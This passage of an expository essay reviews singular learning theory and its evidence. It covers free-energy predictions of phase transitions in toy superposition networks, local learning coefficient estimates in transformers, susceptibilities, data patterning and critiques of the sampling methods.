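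The essay goes too far, though, when it says that singular models keep the best trade-off between memorization and generalization throughout learning. By the formula L + λ/n, region B gives better predictions than A from n = 200 onwards, but the posterior stays concentrated on A until about n = 1,457. The delay arises because the free energy adds up the losses on each successive example. At n = 200, B's total is still 17 higher than A's, and it takes more than 1,200 further examples to make up the difference. Watanabe notes that, in general, the region the posterior selects is not the one with the smallest prediction error. He adds that such jumps between regions make it hard to tell whether learning is going wrong.

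### Tests in small networks

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested the predicted jump on a network small enough that both the loss and λ can be derived mathematically. The network compresses six inputs, only one of which is nonzero at a time, into two numbers and then reconstructs the inputs. Each input corresponds to an arrow in the plane, and in good solutions the tips of the arrows form regular polygons.

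The network has 18 weights. Rotating a hexagon of arrows does not change the output, which leaves 17 directions in which the loss rises, so λ = 8.5. A pentagon leaves out one input, so the three weights for that input can vary without affecting the loss, and λ = 7. The pentagon's loss is 0.0687 and the hexagon's is 0.0482.

With these numbers, the nL and λ log n terms alone predict a transition from pentagon to hexagon at about n = 445. Chen and colleagues predicted n = 601 because they also included the prior, which penalizes the hexagon's larger weights. They drew 3,000 samples from the posterior for each of ten datasets at every n they tested, and saw the transition between n = 600 and n = 700.

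This is good evidence for the theory in a case where one can check it. It also qualifies Hoogland's argument that weight size matters less than λ because it affects only the bounded terms. The argument holds in the limit, but here weight size moved the predicted transition by about a third.

Chen and colleagues also trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at known polygon solutions, and the estimated λ rose as the loss fell. But they never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon, the clearest transition in the posterior. They suggested that this transition may be possible but very unlikely at any one step. They proposed the weaker hypothesis that transitions during training have counterparts in the posterior. Their calculations supported this for all but two of the transitions they observed, and were inconclusive for those two.

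If free energy governs which transitions happen, it might also predict how long they take. Lakkapragada (2025) tested this idea in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, using a rate law from chemistry in which the logarithm of the waiting time depends linearly on the change in free energy. He trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53, using 40% of the possible pairs. Of the 500 networks, 168 "grokked", meaning that they first memorized the training pairs and only later learned to answer the rest.

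The fitted line had a negative slope but explained little of the variation. Lakkapragada considers the slope consistent with the law, although the formula as printed implies a positive one. When he repeated the test on 60 toy superposition networks, the sign of the slope depended on how he detected the transitions, and he called the result inconclusive. The law may also use the wrong quantity. The speed of a chemical reaction depends on the height of the energy barrier between its start and end, and the energy difference between those two points does not determine that height. Lakkapragada lists estimating such barriers as future work.

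He also compared estimates of λ with known values. For linear networks with a narrow middle layer, the estimates followed the predicted curve, but with coefficients 13–14% too low. For polynomials with up to about 1,000 coefficients and 500 data points, they fell below the expected value, which is half the number of coefficients. This may be because high powers of small numbers hardly affect the loss, and because 500 points are too few for the large-n formula to apply. Lakkapragada instead suggests that restricting the inputs to an interval makes different polynomials equal, but two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval.

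### Objections to the explanation

Hoogland's biggest doubt in *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* is whether results about the posterior apply to SGD. Carroll shares this doubt and calls the relationship between SGD and the posterior a key open problem. He replies that the two may favor the same regions, citing work by Mingard and colleagues. A reader of Carroll's introduction added that large language models often see each training example only once, so the number of training steps and the amount of data grow together, and Carroll broadly agreed.

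The random-label experiment makes it hard to treat the posterior and SGD as equivalent. A typical random labeling has a free energy of at least about 2.3n, so a region that memorizes it can do essentially no better than a region that guesses. The posterior should therefore favor memorization little or not at all, yet SGD memorized the labels completely. The mismatch runs the other way in Chen and colleagues' missing hexagon, where the posterior moved to a better solution and SGD did not. Neither result rules out a looser connection through the shape of the loss landscape, but they show that one can't assume ordinary training will favor the same solutions as the posterior.

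Even for a perfect Bayesian learner, the formula also doesn't explain why real data and real architectures should provide any region that is both accurate and simple. It determines which region wins once the losses and values of λ are known, and the example of regions A and B took these as given. If no region were both accurate and simple, the posterior would still favor the best one available, and its predictions could be poor. Hoogland acknowledges this, writing that "some mystery remains". An answer would need to explain what is special about natural data and about the way networks represent functions.

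A critic made a related point in the comments on Carroll's post. Carroll had defended his title against the suggestion that he claim only that networks "can" obey Occam's razor. The critic replied that even this would be somewhat inaccurate, because any preference for simple functions must come from the prior and from the way weights map to functions, and in the critic's view SLT explains little about either.

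For example, suppose a model has to learn a single number, and its output is its one weight v. Every possible answer then has λ = 1/2. If the output is instead 7 + v³, the squared loss near the answer 7 is v⁶, so 7 has λ = 1/6 while every other answer still has λ = 1/2. The number 7 is now the "simplest" answer, but only because of how someone wrote down the model. One could build a singular model that favors useless functions in the same way.

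The objection seems right that a low λ does not show that a function is simple in any ordinary sense, and that being singular is not enough to make a model generalize well. But SLT still adds to older arguments that simple functions occupy more of weight space. As Furman and Lau explain, the classical version assumed that the loss is quadratic near its minimum, which fixes the exponent at d/2 and leaves only the curvature to distinguish solutions. SLT gives the correct exponent and so predicts how the favored region changes as data accumulate.

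## From thermodynamics to statistical physics: the programme since 2023

The free energy formula describes a region of weight space by its loss and its complexity. These determine which region the posterior favors, but not what the networks in that region compute. The essay closes by distinguishing why networks can generalize from how they do it, and proposes correlation functions as a way to study how they do it.

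A correlation function is an average of a product of variables, such as E[wᵢwⱼ] for two weights under the posterior. In the earlier network f(x) = abx, the data require ab = 1. In the network f(x) = ax, the data require a = 1, and a second weight b has no effect on the output. In both cases the best weights form a smooth curve in the (a, b) plane, and λ = 1/2. With plenty of data, however, E[ab] is close to 1 in the first network and, if the prior on b is symmetric around zero, equal to 0 in the second. So λ reflects the single constraint in each network, while the correlation function shows whether that constraint links a and b.

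Hoogland called the study of single quantities such as λ a thermodynamics of learning, and the study of correlation functions a statistical physics of learning. The two overlap, because derivatives of the free energy are themselves correlations. If each training example has its own inverse temperature, the second derivatives of the free energy with respect to these inverse temperatures are, up to a sign, the covariances between the losses on pairs of examples. The singular fluctuation ν depends only on the variances of the losses on individual examples.

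The proposal fits the July 2023 agenda of developmental interpretability, since one could measure correlation functions at successive points in training and watch structure form. The essay doesn't make this connection explicitly, saying only that Timaeus was importing the tools of statistical physics into learning theory to investigate structure. It adds that physicists took decades to establish statistical physics the first time, and that Hoogland hoped to be faster.

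### An older statistical physics of learning

Physicists had by then been applying these tools to neural networks for 35 years, although the essay says the tools had "been neglected by learning theory". In "The space of interactions in neural network models" (1988), Elizabeth Gardner studied the perceptron, a network with one layer of weights that outputs the sign of a weighted sum. She calculated the fraction of its weight space that gives the correct labels to a set of random patterns. For large networks this fraction reaches zero at two patterns per weight. The random-label experiment, 28 years later, tested a related question in practice, whether networks can be trained to fit random labels.

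Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby turned from memorization to generalization in "Statistical mechanics of learning from examples" (1992). They put a Gibbs distribution over the weights, which is the same as the posterior with an inverse temperature, and calculated how test error falls as the number of examples grows. For smooth networks, the error falls gradually, as a power law. A perceptron whose weights can only be +1 or −1 jumps from poor to perfect generalization at about 1.24 examples per weight, a phase transition in the physicist's sense. Correlation functions were central to this work. One of its main quantities, the overlap between two networks drawn from the same distribution, is an average of products of their weights.

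In "Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas" (2017), Martin and Mahoney applied this tradition to the random-label experiment. They argued that two control parameters are enough to explain the result qualitatively: the amount of data relative to the size of the network, and a temperature that describes the training method. Randomizing labels reduces the effective amount of data, which can push a network from a phase where it generalizes into one where it memorizes.

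Hoogland's claim is therefore fair to the computer-science tradition that the essay surveys, but wrong about the study of learning as a whole. A later paper that he co-wrote, *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025), does cite LaMont and Wiggins for the idea of treating a network as a Bayesian statistical mechanical system.

SLT still adds to the older calculations, which usually assumed random inputs and a simple architecture, and let the network and the dataset grow together. SLT keeps the network fixed while the data grow, and it applies to almost any architecture and to data with realistic structure. But it has to assume that examples vastly outnumber weights, which the older theory did not. SLT has also led to a way of measuring the complexity of a particular trained network, and most of the work since 2023 depends on this measure.

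### Stages of training

The measurement starts from a trained network with weights w* and samples other weights near it from a local version of the posterior:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The second term keeps the samples close to w*. The sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), works like ordinary training with random noise added to each step. The estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC) is nβ times the average rise in loss:

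λ̂ = nβ (E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*))

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked this estimate while training a small transformer, the standard architecture for language models. The model had 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. They marked a boundary wherever the LLC curve briefly leveled off, then looked for changes in the network's behavior and internal structure.

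| Training steps | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and the use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | The first part of the induction circuit |
| 8,500–17,000 | The rest of the induction circuit |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

The induction circuit continues repeated sequences. If "Marie Curie" appeared earlier in a text and "Marie" appears again, heads in the first layer have already marked "Curie" as the token that came after "Marie". A head in the second layer finds that mark and predicts "Curie".

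Four of the five stages match a recognizable change, and other training runs gave similar stages. This is good evidence that the LLC detects something real, though Hoogland and colleagues note that they have not shown changes in the loss landscape to cause the changes in structure. They also expect changes in larger models to be more gradual, which makes the stages a weaker notion than the phase transitions the July agenda was meant to build on.

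The LLC also fell in some stages, including the third. The standard SLT account describes moves to lower loss and higher complexity, so these drops need another explanation. A fall in λ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say that a full explanation is an open problem. In a second transformer, trained on linear regression, the LLC dropped sharply while many weights in the normalization layers went to zero. During this period, the network kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones.

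A single λ for the whole network can't show which part is changing. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated λ separately for each attention head and for different kinds of data. The heads of the same small model had similar values early in training, then diverged. By the end, λ was lower for heads that follow a simple rule, such as continuing a repeated sequence or closing a bracket, than for heads that had memorized many common phrases. This fits the interpretation of λ as the amount of information needed to specify the weights, since a rule takes less information to specify than a long list of phrases.

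### Susceptibilities

A magnet's susceptibility is the change in its magnetization when one applies a weak external field. Baker and colleagues define a similar quantity for networks, with a small change in the training data as the field. Suppose that a fraction h of the data comes from a new source, such as computer code. The expected loss becomes (1 − h)L + hL′, where L′ is the loss on the new source. For any quantity A(w) that depends on the weights, the susceptibility is the rate at which its posterior average changes with h, divided by nβ. Differentiating the posterior gives

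χ = −Cov(A, L′ − L)

The covariance is computed under the original posterior, so one can predict the response to new data without retraining on it. Physicists use the same relation to calculate a magnet's response from its natural fluctuations.

This is the closest anyone has come to carrying out the essay's proposal, though A and L′ are usually losses rather than single weights. Near a minimum, one can approximate these losses by polynomials in the weights, so their covariance is built from averages of products of up to four weights. Losses also have the advantage that, unlike E[wᵢwⱼ], they don't depend on how the neurons are numbered and scaled.

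The main result concerns the induction circuit in the same 3-million-parameter model. Baker and colleagues sampled weights near the trained network, varying one head at a time, and recorded for each sample how much the overall loss rose and how the loss on particular tokens changed. If changes to a head that raise the overall loss also make a token harder to predict, the susceptibility is negative and the head probably helps to predict that token. If they make the token easier to predict, the susceptibility is positive and the head probably works against it. These signs are relative to the head's average over all tokens.

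They did this for 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, which gave a table with a row for each token and a column for each head. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of joint variation. The first pattern was nearly the same for all heads and related to where words begin and end. The second separated the heads in the induction circuit from all the others. The circuit's heads favored repeated sequences, and the other heads worked against them.

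The analysis used no information about which heads belonged to the circuit. If each head's sign were a coin toss, the correct split of eight heads would have a 1 in 128 chance of appearing. It appeared in both layers and in all four models trained from different random starts. But the second pattern accounts for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. The researchers already knew about the circuit, so the result validates the method but is not a new discovery.

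Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, looked for unknown structure in Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million parameters. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and grouped tokens that the model's attention heads responded to in similar ways, which gave 510 clusters. Asterisks used for multiplication and for emphasis fall into different clusters, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" share one.

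About half of the clusters (259) matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a related model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal activity using only a few active features at a time. The agreement is encouraging because the two methods use different information. The clusters also persisted in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but this may only show that the models learned the same patterns from the same text, not that they process them in the same way. When Gordon and colleagues searched the larger models from scratch, they found fewer clusters (between 241 and 358), although larger models have presumably learned more patterns.

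### Choosing data to produce a structure

If susceptibilities predict how a network responds to a change in data, one can also work backwards from a desired response to the data that should produce it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call this the dual of interpretability. They arrange the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, so that a small change dh in the data mixture shifts the measured quantities by dμ = χ dh. The smallest change in data that gives a desired shift is then

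dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that may not have one.

For their first test, on the induction circuit, they retrained the small language model with zero, one, two or four times the normal weight on the tokens that the second pattern had picked out. With zero weight, induction heads hardly formed. With four times the weight, they formed earlier, and the models often had three instead of the usual one or two. This is a fairly easy test, since one would expect a network to learn less about repetition if repeated sequences don't count in training.

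In the second, harder test, small transformers had to classify sequences of parentheses as correctly nested or not. The training data left out incorrectly nested sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, such as ")(", so a network could reach zero training loss either by checking the nesting or by counting. When the losses are equal, the free energy formula favors the rule with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find training examples that should raise λ for one rule more than for the other, and trained 100 new networks on each modified dataset. They then measured how often the networks rejected the omitted sequences, as a network that checks nesting would.

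| Training data | Mean rejection rate | Intended effect on λ | Measured effect on λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31% | – | – |
| More "almost nested" sequences | 0.4% | Raise it for nesting | Rose for nesting |
| More "almost equal" sequences | 49.7% | Raise it for counting | Fell for both, more for nesting |

Both datasets moved the networks in the intended direction. The second did so in an unintended way, possibly because the linear equation holds only for very small changes in data. The experiment is also relevant to whether results for the posterior apply to SGD, because ordinary training followed a prediction based on λ. But a person could probably have guessed the first dataset without theory, because its "almost nested" sequences look correct except for extra closing parentheses at the end, so they directly reward counting.

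In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 15 million parameters to generate grids in which the occupied cells form a connected path from bottom to top. They used susceptibilities to predict that the network would learn about paths more easily from sparsely filled grids. Retraining confirmed this. Networks trained on more of the sparse grids learned to make connected paths faster, and those trained on more of the dense grids learned more slowly. This may be because a sparse grid has fewer alternative paths, so more of its cells have to be occupied for a connected path to exist.

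### Description length

The essay listed the exact link between λ and description length as an open question. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025), which Hoogland co-authored, answered part of it. The paper considers a sender who transmits a dataset in two parts, first the name of a model and then the data in a code based on that model. It proves that some such two-part code exceeds the shortest possible average length only by the λ and m terms of the free energy formula, plus bounded terms. The proof uses the same volumes as that formula, because a model's name needs to be only precise enough to keep the expected loss within about 1/n of the minimum. The theorem assumes that some setting of the weights matches the source of the data exactly, an assumption Hoogland had criticized in January 2023.

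They also compared λ with practical compression in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. At each checkpoint they rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher estimated λ could be rounded less before reaching that loss increase, and the relation was nearly linear over much of training (R² = 0.98).

This is weaker support for the theory than it looks. Both quantities rise during training, so they would correlate even if they had little to do with each other. The theory also describes very small increases in loss, whereas an increase of 0.5 cuts the typical probability of the correct token by about 39%. Urdshals and colleagues say their estimates depend on the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true λ.

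### Doubts about the measurements

The most serious criticism so far comes from outside the group. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) examined the sampler in Pythia-1B. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times the weight's size and changed the model's predictions. When it was kept close enough to the trained weights to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the prior. Published estimates for models of this size may therefore not describe the neighborhood of the trained network.

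Such estimates could still be useful as a measure of how well a network tolerates large random changes to its weights. That would also explain the link with compression, because rounding the weights changes them too.

Ji and colleagues then tested whether the geometry of the loss shows which parts of a network matter for a task. They used direct interventions to identify a circuit for matching brackets, and followed all 144 heads and other components through 154 checkpoints. Changes in a component's curvature were moderately correlated with changes in its effect on the task (a median partial rank correlation of 0.51), but most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. A count of constrained directions, the measure closest to λ, was more specific to each component, but it did not track the growth of circuit components that had already formed.

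These results cast some doubt on the essay's rejection of curvature as a basis for studying singular models. But in the smaller regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues found that curvature did not reveal the clear stage boundaries that the LLC did. It is still unclear how much SLT's measurements add to what curvature already shows in large models.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. Baker and colleagues spent about $2,000 to compute susceptibilities for every attention head at one checkpoint of a 410-million-parameter model, and about $5,000 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Ji and colleagues report that by November 2026 researchers had applied this family of methods to a 9-billion-parameter reward model (a network that scores the outputs of other models). That model is still far smaller than the largest language models.

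### Steam engines and learning mechanics

In a 2025 talk, Hoogland returned to thermodynamics, comparing AI safety with the science that followed steam-engine disasters. The comparison gives the programme a practical purpose, since engineers who understand a machine can make it safer. The history fits only partly, because Sadi Carnot's founding 1824 work on thermodynamics was about engine efficiency, and safer boilers also depended on better materials, inspections and legal standards.

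*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026) argues for another physics-style programme besides SLT, a "learning mechanics" that concentrates on the dynamics of training and on large-scale quantities that one can predict and measure. It avoids the doubt about SGD because it studies training directly instead of starting from a posterior. But large-scale quantities alone can't identify the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation, which is what Hoogland wanted from correlation functions.
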